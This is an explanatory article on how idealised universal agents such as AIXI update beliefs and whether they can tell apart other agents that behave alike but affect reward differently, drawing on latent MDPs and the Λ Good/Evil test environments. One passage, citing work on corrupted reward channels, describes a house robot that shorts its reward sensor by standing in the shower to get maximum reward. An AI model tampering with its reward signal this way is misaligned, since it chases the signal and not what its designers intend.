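# Can universal agents tell apart other agents that behave alike but affect reward differently?

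## What is a universal agent, and how does it represent other agents?

A universal agent is a theoretical learner that assumes only that its surroundings follow some rule a computer could carry out. It works out which rule from what it observes and the rewards it gets. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires calculations that no computer can finish. Researchers use it to study how an agent would learn if computation had no limits.

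The learner's environment may also contain other agents, such as opponents in a game, people, or other machines. Some increase the learner's reward and others reduce it, but a helpful agent and a harmful one may have exactly the same observable behavior. How a universal agent interprets such a pair depends on how it represents other agents. AIXI represents them in a slightly odd way that follows from the standard framework.

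### Actions, percepts and rewards

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical reward that indicates how well it is doing. The learner and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the learner chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The reward therefore arrives through the same channel as the observation. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), chose this arrangement so that the designer does not have to explain a goal in language. The learner always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the designer decides what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

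Their toy example is a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins one head comes up half the time, so the best plan is to guess 1 every round. With heavily biased coins the best guess may be 0 or 2, and a player who keeps count will notice and switch.

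The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of the next percept for every history and latest action. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment has a current state and that, given this state, the earlier past doesn't matter. The definition here doesn't require this, and it allows an environment to behave one way for a million steps and then change permanently.

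To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the usual one, the expected discounted sum:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

The expectation averages over the futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ produce together. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front only keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. A learner with this discount factor effectively plans about 20 steps ahead.

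Most of the theory keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but this range can still represent an agent that harms the learner if rewards below some neutral point count as losses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that rescaling and shifting all the rewards doesn't change which policies are best, provided the environment never stops producing percepts. A scale from −1 to 1 can therefore become a scale from 0 to 1 with its neutral point at 0.5.

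### Weighing environments by the length of their programs

A learner that knew its environment could simply pick the policy of highest value. A universal agent doesn't know, so it keeps a weight $w(\nu)$ on every environment it considers possible and predicts with the weighted average, the mixture $\xi$:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

After each percept, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying $w(\nu)$ by $\nu(e_t)/\xi(e_t)$. An environment gains weight if it gave the actual percept a higher probability than the mixture $\xi$ did. When two environments are compared, $\xi$ cancels, so the ratio of their weights is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the percept. In the coin game, "the coins are fair" gives two heads a probability of 1/4, while "the coins always land heads" gives it a probability of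 1. Each round of two heads therefore quadruples the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first, and a single tail reduces its weight to zero. A percept to which both hypotheses gave the same probability doesn't change their relative weights.

The starting weights have to come from somewhere. AIXI takes them from a measure of simplicity, the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object:

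$$K(x) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ its length, and $U$ a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long string of random digits has no description much shorter than itself. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates why we should prefer simplicity with an intelligence-test question: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10. But the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data, and 10 is the better answer only because its rule is much shorter.

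An environment has a complexity as well, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Its starting weight is then about

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so every extra bit of program halves the weight, and a rule ten bits longer than its rival starts with roughly a thousandth of the rival's weight. The halving has a natural reading. If someone fed the machine random coin flips instead of a program, a particular program of length $\ell$ would come up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another, and this keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

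These weights make up the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. It includes every computable environment, however contrived, and even random ones, because only their probabilities have to be computable, not their outcomes. The weights depend on the reference machine $U$, but switching machines changes any environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits.

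### AIXI's choice rule

AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictions with planning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it in one line, as the optimal policy in the mixture environment: after each history, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value under $\xi$, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way. One can also write the rule out over programs, much as Aslanides does in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of AIXI and its relatives:

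$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a candidate program for the environment. The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, given the actions taken so far plus some imagined future ones, print exactly the percepts received so far plus some imagined future ones. A program that disagrees with the history at any point drops out, which is all that learning amounts to in this version. Each surviving program counts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The square bracket holds the total reward along the imagined future, with $\gamma_k$ as the discount on step $k$. The sums over percepts take an average over what might happen, and the maxima pick the best action at each point. They alternate because the learner will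 have seen $e_t$ by the time it chooses $a_{t+1}$. The last step considered is $m$, and for a learner with no fixed lifetime one lets $m$ grow without limit. (The programs here are deterministic. A random environment enters as a large family of them, each with its luck written in beforehand.)

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states what the rule guarantees: no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. The man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round, but by then any sensible player has settled on yes. A player who had missed the pattern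 might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, since it was the best choice on the evidence.

The same average gives a definition of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter measure scores a policy by its value in every computable environment, weighted by simplicity:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

In this version, the total reward in each environment is at most 1, so no discounting is needed. A computer that can only play chess gets a very low score, and AIXI gets the highest score possible. But Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that even AIXI may explore too little to find the best policy in its actual environment.

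None of this can run on a real machine. Finding shorter and shorter programs gives better upper bounds on $K$, but no general method can establish that the shortest has been found. AIXI is even harder to compute, since Leike and Hutter proved that it is not limit computable, meaning that no procedure that keeps revising its answer is sure to settle on AIXI's choice. One reason is that two actions may be tied, and establishing that they are exactly equally good is not trivial. The other is the way the original definition treats environments that might stop. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, and uses a slightly different definition of value, avoids both problems and is limit computable. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, that considers only programs of length up to $l$ and running time up to $t$. Its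 computation time is of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, and for 100-bit programs the factor $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$.

AIXI is therefore useful as a standard for analysis. Google DeepMind's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build a modern one. This idealisation helps with questions about what evidence can reveal, because if AIXI can't tell two things apart, the reason isn't a lack of computing power.

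### Other agents as part of the environment

The definitions above mention only the learner and the environment, so another agent, such as a chess opponent or a neighbour, is part of the environment. AIXI has no list of the agents it has met and no separate variable for what any of them wants.

Treating other agents as part of the environment loses nothing mathematically. If several agents act in a shared world, we can fix the policies of all but one and average over what those others privately see. This gives a rule for the probability of the remaining agent's next percept, given its own history and action. Meulemans and colleagues call this rule the learner's personal environment, and it has the same form as any other environment. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give the corresponding construction for games in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form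 (Un)Known Games*. If the game is computable and the other players follow computable strategies, a single program can simulate the game and those players from one player's side, and AIXI's candidates include that program from the start. They also observe that the player's beliefs need not distinguish an opponent from any other part of the environment.

In Hutter's treatment of chess-like games, the environment produces the opponent's moves, which the learner receives as observations, and at the end of the game it issues a reward of 1, 0 or −1 for a win, a draw or a loss. The probability of a sequence of percepts equals the probability of the opponent's moves if the rewards match the rules of the game, and zero otherwise. So one part of the environment's program determines the opponent's moves and another determines the rewards. Reversing the rewards and keeping the rest would give a different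 environment in which the opponent plays exactly as before, and its program need be only slightly longer.

The scheme also lets AIXI learn about opponents that are far from ideal. In standard game theory, the recommended strategy is minimax, the safest play against a perfect opponent. If the opponent makes systematic mistakes, programs that model those mistakes predict its moves better and gain weight. In Hutter's account, AIXI can then depart from minimax to exploit the mistakes.

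A belief about an agent is therefore a belief about which program produces the percepts. Saying that AIXI "thinks a visitor is friendly" can only mean that AIXI gives most of its weight to programs in which dealing with that visitor tends to bring high reward. Some of those programs may contain code that a human reader would recognise as the visitor, with goals and habits, while others may produce the same percepts in a quite different way. Two programs that print the same percepts for every sequence of actions count as the same environment when AIXI chooses its actions.

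Other AIXIs are an exception. Because AIXI is incomputable, a world that contains a second AIXI is also incomputable, so it isn't among the first AIXI's candidates. The usual guarantee that predictions converge on the truth requires the true environment to have some positive initial weight, called a grain of truth, and this condition isn't met here. Wyeth and colleagues restore it by giving programs access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. Agents that follow a fixed, computable pattern don't raise this difficulty, and they are enough to pose the problem of two agents that behave alike.

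A similar problem arises when floor tiles look alike but give different rewards. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested approximations of universal agents on a grid where the learner sees only which of the four neighbouring squares are walls. The learner loses 1 point when it steps on an empty tile. A few tiles are dispensers, which give 100 points with some fixed probability. The learner's observations don't distinguish dispensers from empty tiles, so it can identify a dispenser only by standing on it and receiving the reward.

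Now suppose two visitors come through the learner's house every day by the same route, at the same pace, and stop at the same doors. From the hallway they look and move alike. One leaves something good in each room, worth +1 to the learner if it enters the room, and the other leaves something bad, worth −1. One candidate program has the first visitor leaving the good things and the second leaving the bad, and another has the roles reversed. Can anything in the learner's history shift weight from one of these programs to the other, and what should the learner do until it does?

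## What does it mean for two agents to look the same but differ in reward?

Whether a universal agent can tell two agents apart depends on what is the same about them. Some reinforcement learning researchers describe behavior by its results, such as where an agent ends up in a maze, and others by the actions an agent takes in each situation. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) use actions. They count two agents as identical if there is no chance that either one reaches a point where the other would act differently.

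The visitors have quite different effects because of what they leave in the rooms. Their actions are identical only if leaving something doesn't count as an action. So "the same observable behavior" here means only that the learner's observations of the visitors are the same, even though the rewards differ.

Bayes' rule uses the whole percept, including the reward. A reward of −1 in the kitchen is evidence about the visitor who has just left, as a muddy footprint would be. Two agents with identical observable behavior can therefore leave the learner with very different evidence.

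### Four versions of the house

To use a reward as evidence, the learner has to connect it with a visitor that it can recognise later. This is easy in some versions of the house and impossible in others. In every version, the visitors walk the same circuit of rooms, one a few rooms ahead of the other. In each room, the learner can follow one of them in and collect what that visitor left. We call this a meeting.

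The visitors may be marked, for example if one always wears a red hat and the other a blue hat. The colours don't reveal who is good, but they let the learner keep a separate tally for each visitor. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) used a pair of agents marked in this sense, Good and Evil, in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) explains that the tests show the two agents to the learner as different symbols, which is what marks them.

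Without hats, a learner may still be able to track the visitors. If they never leave the house or change places, the one in front today is the one that was in front yesterday, so a learner that remembers their positions can tell them apart.

Alternatively, both visitors may leave after each meeting, and a coin toss the learner cannot see decides which one walks in front when they return.

Finally, the difference between the visitors may be hidden from the learner. Suppose the good and bad things only change the balance of a bank account that the learner never sees. The learner then receives the same percepts whichever visitor it follows.

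### Indistinguishable environments

Each hypothesis about the visitors is an environment in the sense of the previous section. Two environments $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are indistinguishable if they give every percept the same probability after every history and action:

$$\nu_1(e \mid h a) = \nu_2(e \mid h a) \quad \text{for all } h, a, e$$

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, gives essentially the same definition. He calls two environments equivalent if, under every policy, each history is as likely in one as in the other, so an agent can't tell which one it is in. He also treats the reward as one component of the observation. Two equivalent environments may have quite different hidden states, because the definition compares only the probabilities of histories.

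If two environments are indistinguishable, no amount of experience changes the learner's odds between them. The proof takes only a few lines. By Bayes' rule, the odds after $t$ steps are

$$\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid h_{1:t})}{w(\nu_2 \mid h_{1:t})} = \frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)} \times \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\nu_1(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\nu_2(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}$$

where $h_{1:t}$ is the history up to and including step $t$. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The product is what statisticians call the Bayes factor, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, describes it as the change that the data make to the prior odds. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are indistinguishable, every fraction in the product equals 1. So the product is 1 for every $t$, and the odds stay at the prior odds for ever. A learner that starts at 3 to 1 is still at 3 to 1 after a billion steps.

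The learner can't get around this by acting cleverly. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) writes the probability of a history as the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. The policy's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel when the learner compares the two.

The result concerns the ratio of the two weights, which stays fixed even if both weights grow as percepts rule out other environments. But the odds between two hypotheses about the visitors can change if each hypothesis covers several environments. *The Bayesian Way* notes that data can shift beliefs about something they don't directly bear on, if the prior ties it to something they do reveal. Suppose the learner can't observe which visitor is good. It believes that the front visitor is good with probability 0.8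 if the house is in a town and 0.2 if it is in the country, and that town and country are equally likely. At first its odds on the front visitor are even. Then it hears a tram, concludes that it is in a town, and the odds become 4 to 1. The odds between the individual environments "town, front visitor good" and "town, rear visitor good" were 4 to 1 from the beginning and remain so.

### When the learner's own choices freeze the odds

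The definition requires agreement after every possible history, including those the learner never reaches, but a weaker condition is enough to keep the odds constant. In this on-policy version of the result, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ agree only at the histories and actions that a fixed policy $\pi$ can produce. The product above contains no other factors, so it is still 1, and the odds stay constant as long as the learner follows $\pi$.

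A learner that never enters a room is in this position. It receives a reward of 0 every day whether the visitor in front is good or bad, so it keeps its prior odds, although entering one room might show which it is. Leike notes more generally that an agent receives no evidence about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, define models that make the same distinction. Their unrestricted model of an environment treats two histories as equivalent only if they give the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. Their restricted model compares only the predictions for actions the agent might actually take, and it can be far smaller. Similarly, Raisbeck and colleagues point out that two agents can act identically on every path that a third agent visits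 and still differ elsewhere. For example, the visitors might behave differently only in an attic that the learner never looks into.

If the environments agree only on-policy, the learner could find evidence that tells them apart by acting differently, but if they agree everywhere, nothing it does will help.

### Red hat, blue hat

A learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the marked visitors, "red is good" and "blue is good". The good visitor leaves a reward of +1 and the bad one −1. The learner follows the red hat into a room and receives −1. "Red is good" gave this percept a probability of zero, so one meeting rules it out. The learner now knows that blue is good without having followed the blue hat, but only because it started with just these two hypotheses. A universal agent also gives weight to environments in which both visitors are bad, so it would have to follow the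 blue hat too.

Now make the signal noisy, so that the true sign shows only 80% of the time. Behind the good visitor the learner receives +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, and behind the bad visitor it is the other way round. A reward of +1 behind the red hat multiplies the odds on "red is good" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a reward of −1 multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Behind the blue hat the two factors change places. If $k$ of $n$ meetings favour "red is good", the odds on it are

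$$4^{k} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n-k} = 4^{2k-n}$$

So the odds depend only on the surplus of favourable meetings over unfavourable ones. With eight favourable meetings out of ten, the surplus is six and the odds are 4,096 to 1. *The Bayesian Way* reproduces a common scale on which odds of 3 to 20 are positive evidence, 20 to 150 strong, and anything above 150 very strong. On this scale, a surplus of one (4 to 1) is positive evidence, three (64 to 1) is strong, and four (256 to 1) is very strong.

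No single percept rules out either visitor any more. After ten meetings, there is about a 3% chance that the learner's odds are still even or favour the wrong visitor, and this chance shrinks towards zero with more meetings.

The arithmetic for trackable visitors is the same, with "the one in front" in place of "the one in the red hat". The learner needs a memory, but AIXI has one, since it conditions on its entire history. The weak point is that position is a less secure label than a hat. Suppose there is a 10% chance each night that the visitors change places unseen. If the learner goes to bed believing with probability $p$ that the front visitor is good, it wakes up believing it with probability

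$$p' = 0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)$$

Odds of 4,096 to 1 in the evening become slightly less than 9 to 1 in the morning. More evidence the day before would hardly have helped, because even certainty becomes 9 to 1 overnight. If the chance of a swap is 50%, $p'$ is 1/2 whatever $p$ was, and the visitors can no longer be tracked.

### Knowing the rule without knowing the visitor

With reshuffling after every meeting, the learner may know everything there is to know about how the house works. It may be certain that one visitor is good and one bad, that the true sign shows 80% of the time, and that a fair coin decides who walks in front. Before each meeting, the probability of receiving +1 behind the front visitor is still

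$$\tfrac12 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

If it receives +1, the odds are 4 to 1 that it has just met the good visitor. Then the visitors leave, the coin is tossed again, and the odds on the next visitor are even. A longer history doesn't help, because the past contains no information about the next toss.

A universal agent spreads its weights over environments. In the reshuffled house, it could put all its weight on the right environment and give every percept its correct probability, but still have no idea which visitor it was facing. So learning its environment does not mean it can tell the two visitors apart.

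If the visitors are named Ann and Ben, the environments "Ann is good" and "Ben is good" are indistinguishable in this house, because each visitor is in front with probability 1/2 and swapping the names doesn't change the probability of any percept. The learner can't even establish that the visitors have fixed characters. A house in which a new coin toss decides what the front visitor leaves, whoever that is, would produce the same percepts with the same probabilities. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the general principle that observations from an environment with an unknown random component are indistinguishable from those of a single known environment that averages over it. There is no unique way to divide such an environment into a hidden fact and a rule that depends on it.

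A second learner could make the two houses distinguishable. Say there is one learner behind each visitor at the same meeting, and rewards are noiseless. In the house where exactly one visitor is good, the two learners always receive opposite rewards. In the house where each visitor's gift depends on a separate coin toss, they receive the same reward half the time. Armstrong's stricter notion, counterfactual equivalence, requires that even several agents sharing the same chance events couldn't tell the environments apart. The two houses are therefore equivalent for one learner but not counterfactually equivalent.

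### Longer days between shuffles

So far the coin has been tossed after every meeting. If the visitors change places only overnight, the learner can find out which is which and use this for the rest of the day. In a day of ten rooms with noiseless rewards, it has to guess in the first room, so it averages 0 there. It can then follow the good visitor through the other nine, for an average of 9 a day. A learner told each morning which visitor is good would get 10, and one whose visitors were reshuffled after every room would average 0.

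Baltieri and colleagues analyse a small system of this type, with a hidden state, 0 or 1, and two actions. "Hold" leaves the state alone and "reset" redraws it with a fair coin. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the state. An agent that holds for a long time can accumulate evidence without limit, so a full model of this environment needs infinitely many predictive states. But if a controller always resets after at most two holds, little evidence accumulates between resets, and five predictive states are enough to predict the whole interaction.

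The latent Markov decision process is a standard reinforcement learning model for hidden facts that change only between episodes. In *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021), one of several environments is chosen at random at the start of each episode, and the agent acts in it without being told which one it is. The hidden fact might be a web user's tastes or a patient's undiagnosed illness, two examples from *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024). That paper also notes that some earlier methods work only when episodes are long enough for the agent to identify the environment.

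*Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) studies the special case that most closely matches the visitors. The environment moves in the same way in every episode, and only the reward rule changes. The paper focuses on two equally likely reward rules, with rewards of 0 or 1. The average reward in each situation isn't enough to find a good policy, because the best action may depend on rewards from earlier in the episode. The paper's method therefore also uses correlations between rewards within an episode.

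Applied to the noisy visitors, the idea works out neatly. Count a good reward as 1 and a bad one as 0, and let the learner follow the front visitor through two rooms on the same day. The average reward in either room is 0.5, which is also what a house full of random gifts would give. But the probability of two good rewards is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.34$$

while with independent random gifts it would be 0.25. The excess is 0.09, whose square root is 0.3. Adding this to the average and subtracting it gives 0.8 and 0.2, exactly the two visitors' probabilities of leaving a good reward. The learner has recovered the rule without anybody ever telling it which kind of day it was having. The next morning, the front visitor is good with probability 1/2 all the same.

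In some environments, certain pairs of situations never occur in the same episode, so the agent can't measure their correlation. Kwon and colleagues proved that the agent can still find a nearly optimal policy, but that the number of episodes it needs must grow with the square of the number of state-action pairs.

*Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (2023) gives the learner a hint before each episode, an extra observation that carries some information about the hidden environment. If the good visitor wears the red hat on 90% of days and the blue one on the rest, a learner that knows this starts each day with 9 to 1 odds on which visitor is good, instead of even odds. This version of the house falls somewhere between the marked version and the reshuffled one, because the hat is a mark that sometimes misleads.

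### When the difference never reaches the learner

The 80% in the noisy example was arbitrary. If the true sign shows with probability $s$, each meeting multiplies the odds by $s/(1-s)$ or by its inverse. At 80%, a learner that can tell the hats apart needs about 10 meetings, on average, to reach odds of around 4,000 to 1. At 51%, the factor is only 1.04, and the learner needs about 10,000 meetings to reach the same odds. At exactly 50%, the factor is 1, so the odds never change and the two hypotheses about the hats are indistinguishable.

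This is a hidden difference, and the bank account is another example. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how to construct such a difference for a wide class of environments. The paper separates the true reward, which the designers care about, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A faulty sensor can make the two differ. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

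In any environment of this kind, with rewards between 0 and 1, we can reverse the true reward everywhere, so that $x$ becomes $1-x$. We can then change the fault in the sensor so that it turns $1-x$ into whatever reading it used to give for $x$. The observed rewards are the same as before, so every history the agent could see has the same probability in both environments. But whatever was best in one is worst in the other. If the designers can't rule out any of the possible faults, the robot cannot learn whether the shower is good or bad.

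AIXI's formula contains only the reward it receives, $r_t$. Two environments that differ only in a hidden true reward therefore have the same value for AIXI under every policy. If we say that one visitor reduces the learner's reward in such a case, we mean a reward that somebody else has in mind, such as the designer or the owner of the bank account. In the marked, trackable and reshuffled houses, we mean the reward that AIXI receives and tries to maximise.

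## Which formal environments contain such a pair?

Good and Evil, the marked pair mentioned above, belong to a real family of test environments called Λ (lambda), whereas the house is only an illustration. Hernandez-Orallo (2010) introduced Λ in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*. He wanted a computer to be able to generate the environments and calculate their complexity, and he wanted agents of different ability to get different scores in them.

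### A test for people, animals and machines

Λ provides environments for the anytime universal test described in *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010). The test is based on the Legg-Hutter measure, which can't serve as a test because it requires infinitely many environments and unlimited time in each. The anytime test uses a finite sample of environments, and the examiner can stop at any moment and still have a score.

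The test begins with a very simple environment and a time slot of about a microsecond. After each environment the time slot grows by half, and the complexity level $\xi$ changes according to the agent's average reward $R$:

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \xi\,\frac{R}{2}$$

An agent that averages 0.4 at level 10 goes up to level 12, and one that averages −0.4 goes down to level 8. After about 34 environments, the slot reaches one second, and a person can begin to respond only around then. The final score is the average of $R$ over all the environments.

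If all rewards were positive, an agent that pressed buttons at random would score above 0 and advance to harder levels. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require every environment to be balanced. In a balanced environment $\mu$, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and a randomly acting agent $\pi_r$ has an expected total of 0 in the long run:

$$V^{\pi_r}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\Big] = 0$$

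A negative reward needn't be a punishment. For an ape, they suggest, the lowest third of the scale could mean no fruit, the middle third one piece, and the top third two pieces.

They also require environments to be reward-sensitive, so that the agent's choices can always affect its reward. A deterministic environment is $n$-actions reward-sensitive if, after any sequence of actions, the agent can choose between two equally long continuations of at most $n$ actions that bring different total rewards. Ordinary draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. Scoring a loss in 45 moves above a loss in 25 would fix this.

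### Cells, arrows and trails

An environment for such a test needs a space in which agents can move. A two-dimensional grid is the usual choice, but Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, point out that it favours people and other animals with a built-in sense of direction. Λ uses a graph of cells joined by arrows. Each arrow is an action, and every cell has one outgoing arrow for each available action. At least one of a cell's arrows leads back to it, so an agent can always stay where it is, and at least one leads to a different cell. The graph is strongly connected, which means that every cell can be reached from every other. With only two actions, the graph has to be a ring.

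The cells contain the learner (the agent under evaluation), Good, Evil and possibly other objects. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis in Spanish, gives the fullest description. Good and Evil start in different, randomly chosen cells and may never share one. If both try to enter the same cell, a coin toss decides which one gets in, and the other stays where it is. Good and Evil may take several actions in a single step, while everyone else takes one. Otherwise, the learner could do as well as possible in many environments just by following Good.

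Rewards lie in the cells. At each step Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil a negative one in its own, replacing whatever was there. Then everyone moves. The learner collects the reward in the cell it has entered, which sets that cell to 0, and all remaining rewards halve. If Good drops a reward of 1 at every step and walks along a row of three empty cells, the cells contain these amounts just after each drop:

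| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

At step 3, the learner can collect 1 by entering cell 3 as Good leaves it, 0.5 by entering cell 2, or 0.25 by entering cell 1. Evil leaves the same kind of trail, but of negative rewards. So a reward of −0.25 in an empty cell came from Evil two steps earlier, and the learner has to remember who was there to connect the reward to Evil.

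Good and Evil drop nothing while they share a cell with the learner, so a learner can earn the highest possible reward while spending the whole session with Evil. This can happen in a small example from an earlier thesis, *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (Insa Cabrera, 2010), which has two cells, two actions ("stay" and "move") and drops of size 0.5. Suppose Good and Evil swap cells at every step. A learner that starts in Evil's cell should also move every time. It then always enters the cell Good has just left and collects 0.5, while Evil moves with it and drops nothing. A learner that starts in Good's cell and moves every time collects −0.5 at every step, but it can correct this by staying put once.

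If Good and Evil instead stay still, the learner can collect 0.5 by moving from Evil's cell to Good's, but Good then stops dropping rewards. Leaving would lower the learner's total reward by 0.5 and returning would raise it by 0.5, so even a learner that knows which is which can't keep its average reward above 0 for long. How much a learner gains by telling the two apart therefore depends on how they move.

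Λ is reward-sensitive because a learner can always choose between standing still and a walk that brings a different total reward. If it stands still, it first collects whatever is in its cell and then receives 0 for as long as it stays. Good and Evil can't share a cell, so at least one of them is always outside the learner's cell, leaving a reward that halving never reduces to exactly 0. The learner can walk to this reward because the graph is strongly connected.

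### What the learner sees

At each step the learner receives a list of the cells and their contents. In Insa Cabrera's example with four cells, two actions and two extra objects, the list is

$$\pi\,\omega_2\,A_1 : \ominus : \oplus\,\omega_1\,A_2 :$$

The colons separate the cells. The learner, $\pi$, is in the first cell with object $\omega_2$ and can stay there by taking action 1. Evil, shown as $\ominus$, is in the second cell. Good, shown as $\oplus$, is in the third cell with object $\omega_1$, and the learner can go there by taking action 2. The fourth cell is empty.

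To the learner, the two symbols are arbitrary marks, like the visitors' hats, though they may look like a plus and a minus to us. When Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people a version of the test in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), they chose neutral shapes for this reason, avoiding anything like a skull and crossbones for Evil, and didn't tell participants which shape was which. The test therefore measures, among other things, whether the learner can find out which symbol is worth following.

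The list leaves out the rewards in the cells, so the learner discovers a cell's reward only by entering it. It also leaves out anything the other objects have stored in memory, so those objects can move differently at two moments that look identical to the learner.

Every other object sees the same list, except that Good and Evil both appear as $\odot$. Good and Evil also see each other as $\odot$. Their shared program might be "take action 1 if action 2 leads to a cell containing $\odot$, and otherwise take action 2". When either of them runs this program, $\odot$ refers to the other.

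### Why Good and Evil follow the same pattern

"The same behaviour" here means the same program. Good and Evil may move quite differently, since they start in different cells and the program can respond to its surroundings. The designers chose this arrangement to make the environments balanced.

To see why, imagine a random agent in a session that begins with Good in cell $x$ and Evil in cell $y$. Let $R(x,y)$ be the total reward it collects for one particular series of coin tosses. Now exchange Good and Evil and replay the session with the same tosses. The occupant of cell $x$ runs the same program as before, and so does the occupant of cell $y$. The other objects see $\odot$ in both cells, so they also act as before. The random agent's moves depend only on the tosses. Everyone therefore follows the same route as in the first session, but every reward has the opposite sign:

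$$R(y,x) = -R(x,y)$$

The two starting positions are equally likely, so the expected total is

$$\tfrac12 R(x,y) + \tfrac12 R(y,x) = 0$$

The argument still works if the drops vary in size. The program also determines the sizes, and at a given step Good may drop 0.9 while Evil drops 0.2. After the exchange, Evil drops 0.9 at that step and Good drops 0.2.

Insa Cabrera gives this result for random agents, but the same reasoning applies to any agent whose moves depend neither on the two symbols nor on the rewards. An agent that repeats a fixed route, or always heads for the nearer symbol, whichever it is, averages 0 over the possible starting positions. To do better, an agent has to use its rewards or know in advance what the symbols mean.

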